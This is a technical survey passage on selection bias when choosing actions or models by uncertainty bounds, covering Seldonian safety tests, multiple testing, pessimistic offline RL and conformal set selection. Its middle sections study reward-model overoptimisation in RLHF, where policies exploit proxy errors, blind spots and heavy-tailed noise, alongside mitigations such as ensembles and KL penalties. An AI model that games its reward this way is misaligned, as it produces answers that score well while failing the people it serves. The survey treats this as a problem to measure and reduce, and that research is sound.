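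mean of g on D₁ + 2t × s/√|D₂| ≤ 0.

The tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, from UMass Amherst, calls the doubling "a hack" and says the overconfidence is probably due to overfitting. A short calculation shows why some extra margin is necessary. If the estimate on D₁ were exactly right, a candidate that barely met the undoubled condition would pass the safety test 50% of the time, and one that barely met the doubled condition 95% of the time. If the estimate were too favourable by one standard error of D₁, those chances would fall to 2% and 36%.

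With a 20/80 split, the doubled margin is the ordinary 95% margin for a sample the size of D₁. It is not adjusted for the number of candidates the search compared, so a wide search can still produce candidates that fail. The 2015 method instead handled overfitting by keeping the candidate close to the initial policy when data were scarce, which reduced the 900 episodes on Mountain Car to 400. Both techniques affect only how often the algorithm returns a policy. The guarantee comes from the safety test, so it holds however badly the search predicts.

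The 2019 paper tested the method on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets the insulin dose before each meal. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same split and safety test to training language models.

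The guarantee covers the average behaviour of one policy in a future that resembles the records, so it does not bound the next bill. If the freight company tested its lowest-bound rule this way, it would learn that the bounds fail on 40% of loads, but it would still need a better margin. Prinster and colleagues raise the related limitation that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own output but can't regulate a policy that someone else has trained.

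### Repeating a failed test

Daedalus, the incremental version of the 2015 method, reuses its test records after a failed test. In each round, it adds new records to the search and test sets and tests a new candidate. It empties the test set only after it accepts a policy. Each test has an error rate of at most δ as long as the candidate depends only on the search records, but the chance of accepting a bad policy in at least one of several rounds can exceed δ.

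The 2015 paper put the chance of at least one bad acceptance in k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this limit to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. At δ = 5%, the corrected limit is 50% after ten rounds and reaches 100% after twenty, where it guarantees nothing. The true chance may be lower. After ten rounds, it would be 40% if the results were independent and every candidate fell just short of the standard, by the same arithmetic as for ten hauliers with equal bills.

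Using a failed test to revise the candidate does more damage. If the engineers see that their candidate lost money on long trips in the test records and adjust it for long trips, the new candidate depends on those records, so even the 5% limit for a single test no longer applies. A variant called Daedalus2 has a mild form of this problem. It never empties the test set, even though earlier test results influence which policy collects the next search records. The 2015 paper recommends this variant because the test set keeps growing and the bias should be small.

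In experiments, Daedalus2 wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car and never in the other two problems. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because a test can make this error only when the search proposes a policy worse than the standard, and the standard policies in these experiments left plenty of room for improvement.

A company that wants to repeat tests safely can collect new test records each time or divide δ among the tests, for example by allotting 0.5% to each of ten tests. It also has to decide what to compare each update with. *TAME* (2026), a study of systems that repeatedly improve themselves, shows that losses can accumulate when there are several objectives and each new version has to beat only the latest accepted one. Comparing every version with the same starting point avoids this.

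Splitting the records also leaves fewer for the search. *SNPL* (2025) uses all the records both to search and to compute the bounds. It first narrows the list of policies by a procedure that depends only weakly on the data, then applies adjusted bounds to the policies that remain. Its safety guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit of large samples.

### Making all ten bounds hold at once

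The freight company could instead keep all its calibration records together and widen the bounds until they all hold simultaneously. It can then book any haulier for any reason, because the chosen haulier's bound holds along with the rest. The Bonferroni correction allows each of the ten bounds to fail only a tenth as often, 0.5% of the time, which raises the margin from 1.645 to 2.576. When all ten hauliers would charge the same, the chosen bound fails with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%, instead of 40%.

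The proof needs only the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. It therefore holds however the errors depend on one another. It also holds when the company pools its records across hauliers, provided that the rota gave each haulier an equal share of comparable loads. Even if some hauliers are harder to predict than others, the pooled margin keeps the average failure rate of the ten bounds at 0.5%, so the ten rates add up to at most 5%.

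| Actions | Margin | Failure of the lowest bound, equal costs | Average height of the lowest bound above the true cost | Fewest calibration records for a finite margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 5.0% | 1.64 | 19 |
| 10 | 2.576 | 4.9% | 1.04 | 199 |
| 20 | 2.807 | 4.9% | 0.94 | 399 |
| 100 | 3.291 | 4.9% | 0.78 | 1,999 |

When the errors are normal, the margin grows slowly with the number of actions, but the number of records needed grows in proportion to the number of actions. With a continuous range of actions, such as the designs an optimiser searches, there is no finite number of actions to divide by. The correction can also be much wider than necessary. For example, when the errors come only from noise in the bills, the chosen bound fails 0.5% of the time, although 5% was acceptable.

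When several options are tested on the same data, their errors tend to be correlated, and a bound that accounts for this can be narrower. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses such a bound for language models that generate N answers and return the one with the highest score. The method chooses N from a fixed list, using lower bounds on improvement that hold for all the listed values at once. If no bound is above zero, it keeps the default of one answer. This guarantee is also asymptotic.

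A union bound is less conservative when only a few quantities are uncertain. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) searches for treatments that are not much worse than the standard of care. Each step reveals the outcome of the new treatment, but not what the standard treatment would have done for the same patient. The method puts a conformal upper bound on that missing outcome. With two standard treatments, both bounds must hold, and their error rates add up.

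These errors use up part of the permitted violation rate α. If the conformal bounds together fail with probability at most ε, the rest of the procedure must target a violation rate of (α − ε)/(1 − ε). With α = 5%, one bound with a 1% chance of failure leaves about 4%, and four such bounds leave about 1%. The number of candidate treatments doesn't enter the formula, because the bounds apply to the standard treatments and not to the one the optimiser chose. The method controls the remaining violations by adjusting its caution as outcomes arrive. In experiments on a simulated chemical reaction and on film recommendations, its violation rate stayed below the permitted rate. Few of the violations it flagged were real, so it was more cautious than necessary.

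### Treating each setting as a hypothesis

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to choosing a setting, such as a threshold or a software version. For each setting, the method computes a p-value for the null hypothesis that the setting's risk exceeds the limit α. The p-value is small when the calibration data would be surprising if the risk were that high. The method then certifies a set of settings with a procedure that keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of certifying even one setting whose risk exceeds α, at or below δ. Because this guarantee covers all the certified settings at once, the user can pick any of them, including the one that performs best on the same calibration data.

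In the earlier example of twenty versions of the booking software, suppose the company will accept a version that breaks the budget on at most 10% of loads, and tests each version on 100 loads. A version with a true risk of 10% would have five or fewer breaches with probability 5.8%, four or fewer with probability 2.4%, and two or fewer with probability 0.2%. With δ = 5% and twenty versions, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.25%, so a version needs two or fewer breaches to pass. A version with a true risk of 3% would pass only 42% of the time.

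Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The company lists the versions in advance, with the most promising first, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. Each version now passes with four breaches or fewer, so one with a true risk of 3% passes 82% of the time if it is tested. The company can certify a version that is too risky only if the first such version on the list passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

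The company must choose the order without looking at the calibration data. Any such order gives a valid result, but a weak version near the top can end the testing early. Starting at several points and dividing δ among them makes this less likely. *Learn then Test* also describes learning the order from a separate part of the data. *Available Guardrails* (2026) uses a similar design for systems that may decline to answer. It fixes the starting thresholds on one part of the data and tests downwards on another until the first failure. If no threshold passes for a group of cases, the system gives no answers in that group.

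Fixed-sequence testing certified considerably better settings than Bonferroni in the experiments, which included image labelling with 1,001 possible thresholds. A more general procedure, which passes unused error allowance from certified settings to their neighbours, broke the limits in 10% of runs on another image task. This matched the permitted rate, so the procedure used almost all of its allowance. Bounds that had to hold for every setting at once did poorly, because that requirement is harder to meet than certifying a few good settings.

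Some researchers use a weaker criterion. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) tests several policies on one set of records and keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of unsafe policies among those that pass, at or below δ. A policy picked at random from those that pass is therefore unsafe with probability at most δ, but this limit no longer applies if the company picks the policy with the best test result.

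### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Pessimism builds the safeguard into the choice by ranking actions by the unfavourable end of an uncertainty range, which for costs is the upper bound. The freight company's rule does this and still fails 40% of the time. But in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) prove that pessimism removes the harm that selection does to a learned policy. The difference is in the kind of bound they use.

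They study rewards, but the argument works equally well for costs. Let c be a haulier's expected bill and U the figure by which the company ranks hauliers. Let a be the haulier with the lowest U and b the one with the lowest c. The amount the company overpays by booking a is exactly

c(a) − c(b) = [c(a) − U(a)] + [U(b) − c(b)] + [U(a) − U(b)].

- The first bracket is the spurious correlation between the choice and the error, the source of the optimizer's curse. It is positive when the chosen haulier's figure is too low.
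- The second is the intrinsic uncertainty, the error in the figure for the best haulier, which averages zero when the estimates are unbiased.
- The third is the optimisation error. It is zero or negative whenever the company really does book the haulier with the lowest figure.

For ten equal hauliers ranked by their predicted bills, the three terms average 1.54, 0 and −1.54. In a problem with many steps, each term becomes a sum over the steps. The first term averages over the situations the learned policy reaches, and the other two average over those the best policy reaches.

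Now let U(a) = ĉ(a) + Γ(a), where Γ(a) is a margin at least as large as the error in ĉ(a), for every haulier. No figure is then too low, so the first term can't be positive. Neither can the third. The company's loss is therefore at most U(b) − c(b), which is at most 2Γ(b). This limit depends on how well the company's records cover the best haulier, and a bad haulier with few records can no longer mislead the company.

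Pessimism changes the company's choice only when some estimates are more certain than others, so that their margins differ. Suppose each haulier's bills have a standard deviation of €100. The cheapest haulier has a long-run average of €900 and the other nine have one of €1,000. The company has 100 bills from the cheapest and one from each of the others. If it books the haulier with the lowest recorded average, it picks one of the expensive nine about 79% of the time. If it first adds 2.576 standard errors to each recorded average, it picks one of them 0.4% of the time.

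The advantage reverses when the records contain too few bills from the cheapest haulier. With one bill from the cheapest and 100 from each of the others, choosing the lowest average finds the cheapest about 80% of the time, but choosing the lowest upper bound finds it only 7% of the time. This failure reflects the intrinsic uncertainty, which Jin and colleagues prove no method can eliminate in general, because the records may contain too little information about the best action.

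Pessimistic value iteration applies the same rule to problems with many steps. Working backwards from the last step, it estimates the value of every action, subtracts the margin Γ, chooses the action with the highest result, and passes that reduced value to the step before. An overestimated reward therefore can't spread backwards as it does in ordinary Q-learning. The learned policy's shortfall is at most twice the sum of the margins along the path that the best policy would take.

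### Uniform and marginal validity

The theorem requires uniform validity, which means that with probability at least 1 − ξ over the draw of the records, Γ is at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and step at once. Here ξ is the permitted error rate. When all the bounds hold, even a policy that optimises hard against them can't select an action whose bound is wrong.

Marginal conformal coverage is a much weaker guarantee. With 100,000 kinds of load and ten hauliers, there are a million bounds, and 95% coverage allows 50,000 of them to be too low. In the equal-cost example, the lowest-bound rule selects about 40,000 of these, each for a different kind of load. Both views of pessimism are therefore correct under their own conditions, because choosing by the unfavourable end is safe when the bounds hold uniformly but lowers the coverage of the chosen bounds when they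 hold only on average.

The Bonferroni correction for ten hauliers lies between the two. On average, all ten bounds hold at once for 95% of the loads that arrive, but they may all fail on some rare kind of load. This is enough if the company's choice of haulier doesn't affect which loads come next. In most reinforcement learning problems, actions affect the next state, so a policy can choose actions that lead to rare states whose bounds are too low. This is a reason to require the bounds to be valid over states as well as actions.

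Certifying a setting with Learn then Test doesn't supply this either, because the risk it controls is an average over test cases, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. A certified setting can still perform badly in a few situations, and a policy that later seeks out those situations changes the average.

Extending the Bonferroni correction to all million bounds would raise the margin to about 5.3 if the errors were normal. But a finite conformal margin would need about 20 million calibration records. Jin and colleagues obtain uniform bounds by assuming structure instead. In their main example, expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features, so records from one situation are informative about others. The margin there is

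Γ(x, a) = β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ),

where φ lists the features of the state and action, and Λ summarises how often the records contain similar features. If the features only label each state and action separately, this reduces to β/√(1 + N), where N is the number of matching records. The multiplier β grows with d and with the number of steps. The theorem doesn't require the records to cover every action, but it does require them to come from the same process that the policy will face.

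The pessimistic bound's Γ also covers only the error in an expected value, whereas a conformal cost bound covers the next outcome. With enough records, Γ shrinks towards zero and U approaches the haulier's average bill. If the bills scatter symmetrically, about half of them will then exceed U, even though the policy is nearly optimal. A company that needs a limit on each bill must add a margin for that scatter.

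An enormous margin Γ is uniformly valid but useless. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that once pessimism has removed the spurious correlation, the remaining problem is to find a valid margin that is small enough. The linear theorem leaves a constant in β unspecified, so it gives no numerical margin for a particular set of records. It also doesn't cover neural networks that learn their own features, so designers have to estimate the uncertainty of those networks from the data.

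## Optimising against an uncertainty estimate, 2018 to 2026

Uncertainty estimates contain errors, and a policy that ranks actions by their estimated bounds favours actions whose uncertainty was underestimated. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control.

### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

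Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms. Causal and adversarial Goodhart need someone to intervene in the system or to game the measure. The other two need only selection by a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true goal:

- In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise.
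- In extremal Goodhart, extreme proxy values come from conditions in which the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.

When everything is normal, the regressional form follows the shrinkage formula that Smith and Winkler use against the optimizer's curse. To derive it, let the true value G have mean μ and variance τ², and let the proxy be M = G + ξ, where the noise ξ has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent of G. The covariance of G and M is then τ², and the variance of M is τ² + σ². Set b = τ²/(τ² + σ²). With this choice G − bM has zero covariance with M, and for jointly normal variables zero covariance means independence. Observing M = m therefore reveals nothing about G − bM, whose mean stays at μ − bμ, and so

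E[G | M = m] = μ + b(m − μ).

The expected true value therefore keeps rising as the proxy rises. If τ and σ are both 1, the option with the highest proxy out of 100 has an average proxy of 3.55 and an average true value of 1.77. Out of 10,000, the averages are 5.45 and 2.72, so selecting from more options still raises the true value, but only half as much as it raises the proxy.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid regressional Goodhart, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest form to beat, using Bayes' rule. The two claims are compatible because the gap between proxy and goal always appears, but a decision-maker who knows the two variances can predict its size. Extremal Goodhart is harder because the variances measured on ordinary cases don't apply to extreme ones, either because the fitted model was too simple for the full range or because the process itself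 changes. For example, a wind gauge may read too low above its design speed, and data from calmer days won't reveal that.

### Light and heavy tails

The reassuring result for normal errors depends on large errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest proxy values.

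Suppose the true values are standard normal but the noise follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces occasional huge errors. The expected true value then peaks at about 1.0 when the proxy is a little above 3. It falls to 0.4 at a proxy of 10 and 0.2 at a proxy of 20, because a proxy that high almost certainly comes from a huge error on an ordinary option.

Much of the research on this problem concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. Developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Overestimating a reward has the same effect as underestimating a cost. Training usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence between the new model and the original, to keep the language model's answers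 where the reward model is reliable. This divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of the natural log of the ratio between each answer's new and original probabilities, measured in nats.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can raise the probability of errors above some large t to about 1/t, which adds at least 1 to the average reward, while the KL divergence from the base policy shrinks towards zero as t grows. If the base policy's chance of an error above t is 1/t³, the divergence is about 0.013 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.00003 at t = 1,000,000. With standard normal errors, the same change produces a divergence of about 5 nats at t = 10 and 50 at t = 100. In either case, the true quality of the answers need not improve.

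The result reverses when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. Relaxing the penalty then leads to policies with arbitrarily high true value. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models mostly looked light-tailed. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found only sequences so improbable that using the best of them 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13 nats and raise the reward by 0.03 points. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but Kwa and colleagues think they are probably not independent of quality, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

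### Exploiting the spread

Many methods use a bound of the form

U(a) = ĉ(a) + k × s(a),

where s is an estimated spread, such as the disagreement among several models. The bound can be too low because ĉ is too low or because s is too small, and a policy that minimises U looks for both.

Errors in s alone can cause harm. In the earlier freight example where selection did no damage, the company predicted each haulier's expected bill exactly, and only noise in the bills could push one above its bound. Suppose the company still does so but estimates each haulier's noise from five past bills, then adds 2.132 times the estimated standard deviation to the expected bill. This multiplier, taken from the t distribution, gives each haulier's bound 95% coverage. If ten hauliers have the same expected bill and the same true noise, the lowest bound belongs to the haulier with the smallest estimated standard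 deviation, which is typically less than half the true value. That haulier's next bill exceeds the bound about 17% of the time, and with 100 hauliers this rises to about 30%.

Ensembles of five models are common, but their variance estimates are imprecise. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) puts the relative error of a variance estimated from five reward models at about 71%.

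Blind spots, where the model is confident but badly wrong, are more damaging. Suppose one action in 100 is a blind spot with a true cost of 3 and a bound of 1.1. Every other action has a true cost of 1 and a valid bound of 1.5. Coverage on randomly drawn actions is 99%. The policy draws n actions at random and takes the one with the lowest bound.

| Actions drawn | Chance of choosing a blind spot | Average bound of the chosen action | Average true cost |
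|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.50 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.46 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.25 | 2.27 |
| 500 | more than 99% | 1.10 | 2.99 |

The harder the policy searches, the better its bounds look and the more it pays.

Raising k can make this worse. Suppose the blind spots have a predicted cost of 1.0 and an estimated spread of 0.05, and the other actions have 0.9 and 0.3. With k = 2, these give the bounds above. A policy that ranked actions by predicted cost alone would choose a blind spot only if it had no alternative. Once k passes 0.4, a policy that ranks them by their bounds chooses a blind spot whenever it finds one, because the penalty falls mainly on actions whose spread isn't underestimated. The blind spots' bounds become valid only at k = 40, where every other action's bound is 12.9.

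### Reward models and ensembles, 2022 and 2023

Measuring this in real systems requires a reliable judge of true quality, and human judges are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the judge. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, which returns the highest-scoring of n answers.

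The judge's score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n, the judge's score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and that divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. It implies that the gain vanishes at four times the divergence at which it peaks. If the peak came at n = 32, or 2.5 nats, all the improvement would be gone at about n = 60,000, or 10 nats. Regressional Goodhart with normal noise can't produce such a decline, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal form. More training data for the proxy reduced the effect.

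A year later, two groups tested ensembles as a remedy and reached different conclusions. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. They compared combining the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In some runs, they also flipped 25% of the labels to simulate disagreement among human labellers.

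In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, or 8.4 nats, performance did not decline under the two cautious rules, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A KL penalty alone had to be 20 times larger to stop it, which reduced performance considerably.

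In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used preferences from human annotators. They trained five language models from scratch and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores differed on the answers that optimisation selected. Ensembles helped most when their members were pretrained separately. In a summarisation task, one evaluator preferred the selected summary to the original model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

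Even the better ensembles shared errors. After training for helpfulness, about 50% of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers annotators preferred. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, while those from models trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. All the ensemble members scored these changes favourably, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same way.

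Different experimental designs explain part of the disagreement. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the judge had also produced the training labels, so a flaw in the labels could not count as an error. Random label flips also tend to produce errors that differ between models, the kind an ensemble can detect.

Suppose each of five models has an error with a standard deviation of 1, and half of the error variance is common to all five. Averaging the models lowers the standard deviation only to 0.77, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.71. The models' disagreement reflects only the half they don't share. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that a growing ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward when its members' errors are unbiased and differ, but that shared errors remain.

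### Uncertainty penalties in 2026

Hahami and colleagues show that the three ensemble rules are versions of one formula. If r is the uncertain reward, the effective reward is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where β limits how far an imagined adversary may distort the reward's distribution. As β grows this becomes the mean, and as β approaches zero it becomes the lowest member's score. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² it is μ − σ²/(2β), which supplies a value for the penalty's multiplier that designers otherwise tune by hand. But the exact formula never gives a result below the lowest member's score. If all five members overrate an answer, no choice of β corrects it. The theory assumes that the reward distribution is right, and Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments.

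In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a penalty that doesn't rely on an ensemble. They trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers to school mathematics problems. A large error on a new answer means the answer is probably unusual, so they subtracted a multiple of the squared error from the reward. They generated up to 512 answers per question with a small Llama model and checked whether the selected answer was correct. The questions came from GSM8K, which also supplied the training problems; MATH-500, a harder mathematics test; and BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning.

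| Test | Reward model alone, best N → N = 512 | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On familiar questions, the penalty prevented most of the decline in accuracy and raised its peak. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy still fell by 7.5 points and selection worked best without the reward model, because a penalty can't correct a reward that favours wrong answers on most questions.

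Some of the benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the penalty moved a long, wrong answer that ignored the requested format from first place among 1,000 to 996th. The results also depended on the second network reproducing the features somewhat poorly. Larger versions reproduced them about twice as accurately, but selection with them was correct 78% to 80% of the time at N = 512, compared with 81% to 82% with the simpler versions. Yu and colleagues explain that a network that is too good also reproduces the features of unusual answers, so its error can no longer be used to identify them.

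Caution at an earlier stage may not help either, although the evidence for this is weak. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a model offline at three levels of conservatism (how strongly training held the model to its starting behaviour). They then optimised each version against the mean score of three reward models. Their measure of cumulative damage rose with conservatism, from 31 to 43 to 146. But three results fall into a perfect order by chance one time in six, so the reported significance below 5% can't be right for a rank correlation. The paper also defines its gap as proxy minus true reward but wrongly treats negative gaps as overestimates by the proxy, when they are underestimates.

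### Ensemble upper bounds on cost

In constrained reinforcement learning, the same kind of bound can replace the cost critic's single prediction. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, train several critics on fixed records and use

mean predicted cost + k × standard deviation across the critics.

The method updates the policy to increase reward when the cost bound is well below the budget, and to reduce cost when the bound is well above it. In between, it combines the two updates so that neither undoes the other. In all three cases, a penalty keeps the policy close to the behaviour that produced the records.

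On four simulated running tasks, the method's costs were between 0% and 89% of the budget. Each of the six rival methods exceeded the budget on at least one task, some more than tenfold. On the half-cheetah task, one rival method that also estimates cost pessimistically had a cost 14.7 times the budget.

These results don't show how much the ensemble contributed. The main experiments vary the cost limit and the strength of the pull towards the recorded behaviour, but not k or the number of critics. The paper's cost guarantee doesn't use the ensemble either. It bounds the learned policy's cost using the policy's divergence from the recorded behaviour, and the bound is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, it exceeds the largest possible cost unless the divergence is below about 0.00005 nats. The good results are therefore evidence for the method as a whole, and may come mostly from staying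 close to the recorded behaviour. A policy that drifted to states where all the critics agreed on a cost that was too low would pass the check, as the summaries and lists passed the reward ensembles.

### What limits the pressure

The best argument for uncertainty penalties is that they help in practice. They raised the peak and prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, and they let Coste and colleagues use a far weaker KL penalty. A designer choosing between a single model and a penalised ensemble has good reason to prefer the ensemble.

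"Moderate optimisation" has no fixed meaning. The penalty on BigBench-Hard failed within 5.2 nats of divergence, while the ensemble rules of Coste and colleagues worked up to 8.4 nats. How much optimisation a penalty can withstand depends on whether its spread is large where the errors are large, and ordinary test data contain too few extreme cases to check that. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing divergences across optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain.

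Limits on the search don't depend on the spread being right. The simplest are to consider fewer candidates or to stop training early. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the true reward at a given divergence. According to Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the harm from reward errors grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. The best policy under a penalty of strength λ multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/λ), where r is its predicted reward, then rescales. Overrating an answer by one point therefore multiplies its weight before rescaling by about 7 when λ is 0.5 and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

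Fresh labels also help. If developers divide the same distance d into several rounds and train a new reward model for each, the curves fitted by Gao and colleagues predict a gain that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This prediction assumes that every new model is as reliable as the first. The extra labels also don't remove the regressional part of the loss.

In the blind-spot example, a policy can choose blind spots up to 8% of the time under a KL limit of 0.1 nats, 36% under a limit of 1 nat, and 100% under a limit of 4.6 nats. A cap on the probability ratio itself is easier to interpret than a KL limit. If a policy picks no action more than five times as often as the random draw does, it can choose blind spots at most 5% of the time, whatever it optimises.

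## Choosing the smallest of several conformal sets, 2021 to 2026

The same bias appears when developers choose among conformal sets instead of actions. They often have dozens of predictors for one outcome, such as random forests with different settings, and each predictor gives a valid set. Developers want the smallest set because smaller sets are more useful, but picking it favours sets that are too small by mistake.

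### One model for every case

Yang and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Finite-sample Efficient Conformal Prediction*, compare two ways to choose a model. Efficiency-first selection calibrates every model on the same records and keeps the one with the narrowest sets, without any correction. Validity-first selection splits those records in two, picks the model with the narrowest sets on one part, and recalibrates its margin on the other, so the usual guarantee holds in full. But each step then has fewer records, which tends to widen the sets.

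For efficiency-first selection among K models, the union bound guarantees coverage of only 1 − Kα, which is zero for ten models at a 90% target. Yang and Kuchibhotla prove a much better bound for n independent calibration records. Coverage is at least

(1 + 1/n)(1 − α) − (√(½ ln 2K) + ⅓)/√n.

With 100 models, 1,000 records and a 90% target, the first term is 90.1% and the second subtracts 6.2 percentage points, so the guaranteed coverage is about 84%. With 10,000 models and the same number of records, it is still 82%. With 100 models and 100,000 records, it rises to 89.4%.

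The number of models matters little because large calibration errors are rare. A model's margin is wrong only to the extent that the share of calibration scores below it differs from the true probability. Even the largest such difference among thousands of models is probably small, and the chosen model's coverage can't be off by more than that.

The bound is also conservative. If the 100 models were equally good and had independent scores, the narrowest would be the one whose margin was lowest by chance, and it would cover about 87.5% of new cases. Real models share many of their errors, which further reduces the loss of coverage. Yang and Kuchibhotla tested 1,200 candidate sets on six public datasets. Efficiency-first selection kept coverage close to 90% and produced sets 7% to 18% narrower than those from validity-first selection. On synthetic data, its coverage fell as low as 85% in small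 samples.

*Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much coverage image classifiers lose when developers tune and calibrate them on the same images. With 1,000 images, the loss was negligible for most methods, which tune only a few numbers, but large for two that tune many. One of those two lost about half as much coverage with 10,000 calibration images as with 6,000.

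Developers who need an exact guarantee can lower α by the amount the bound allows for. In the example with 100 models, this would raise each model's target coverage from 90% to about 96%. With only 100 records, that amount is more than 10 points even for two models, so the sets become infinite.

### Putting the trial outcome inside the selection

ModSel-CP, a method by Liang, Zhu and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, keeps the exact guarantee without a further split. Efficiency-first selection loses coverage because it uses the scores of the calibration cases but not the score of the new case, so the cases are no longer exchangeable once it has picked a model. Adding the new case to the selection would restore the symmetry, but its outcome is unknown. ModSel-CP therefore tries every possible outcome y:

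1. Add the new case, with trial outcome y, to the n calibration cases, and compute all n + 1 scores under each model.
2. For each model, take the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest of these scores as its margin.
3. Select the model whose sets are narrowest on average with that margin.
4. Keep y in the final set if its score under the selected model is no larger than that model's margin.

When y is the true outcome, the selection treats all n + 1 cases alike. The rank argument from ordinary conformal prediction then applies to the selected model's scores, so coverage is at least 1 − α, assuming only exchangeability.

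Trying every outcome is unnecessary, because adding one score can lower a model's margin by at most one rank. In the earlier example with 999 records, a trial outcome can lower the margin only from the 950th smallest calibration score to the 949th. Another model can therefore replace the efficiency-first winner only if its 949th smallest score is no larger than the winner's 950th. When the score is the absolute prediction error, the final set combines intervals around the predictions of the winner and every model that meets this condition, all with the winner's margin.

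Suppose the winner predicts a bill of €1,000 with a margin of €50, and a rival with a 949th score of €49.90 predicts €1,020. The final set then runs from €950 to €1,070 instead of €950 to €1,050. The correction adds no width when no rival is that close, and little when the close rivals make similar predictions for the new case. Liang and colleagues prove that the extra width vanishes as the amount of data grows, if nearly equally good models make nearly the same predictions.

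They simulated linear data with 300 features, 100 calibration records and up to 200 models, each using a random tenth of the features. Efficiency-first selection lost more coverage as the number of models grew, while ModSel-CP kept its 90% coverage. ModSel-CP's intervals tended to be narrower than those from validity-first selection, and their width was close to that of the best single model and sometimes smaller. The table gives results for a protein structure dataset, with 400 models, 500 calibration records and a 90% target.

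| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency-first selection | 88.1% | 13.56 |
| Efficiency-first selection with α lowered | 99.2% | 19.76 |
| Validity-first selection | 90.2% | 14.44 |
| ModSel-CP | 89.9% | 14.18 |
| ModSel-CP, leave-one-out variant | 89.9% | 14.14 |

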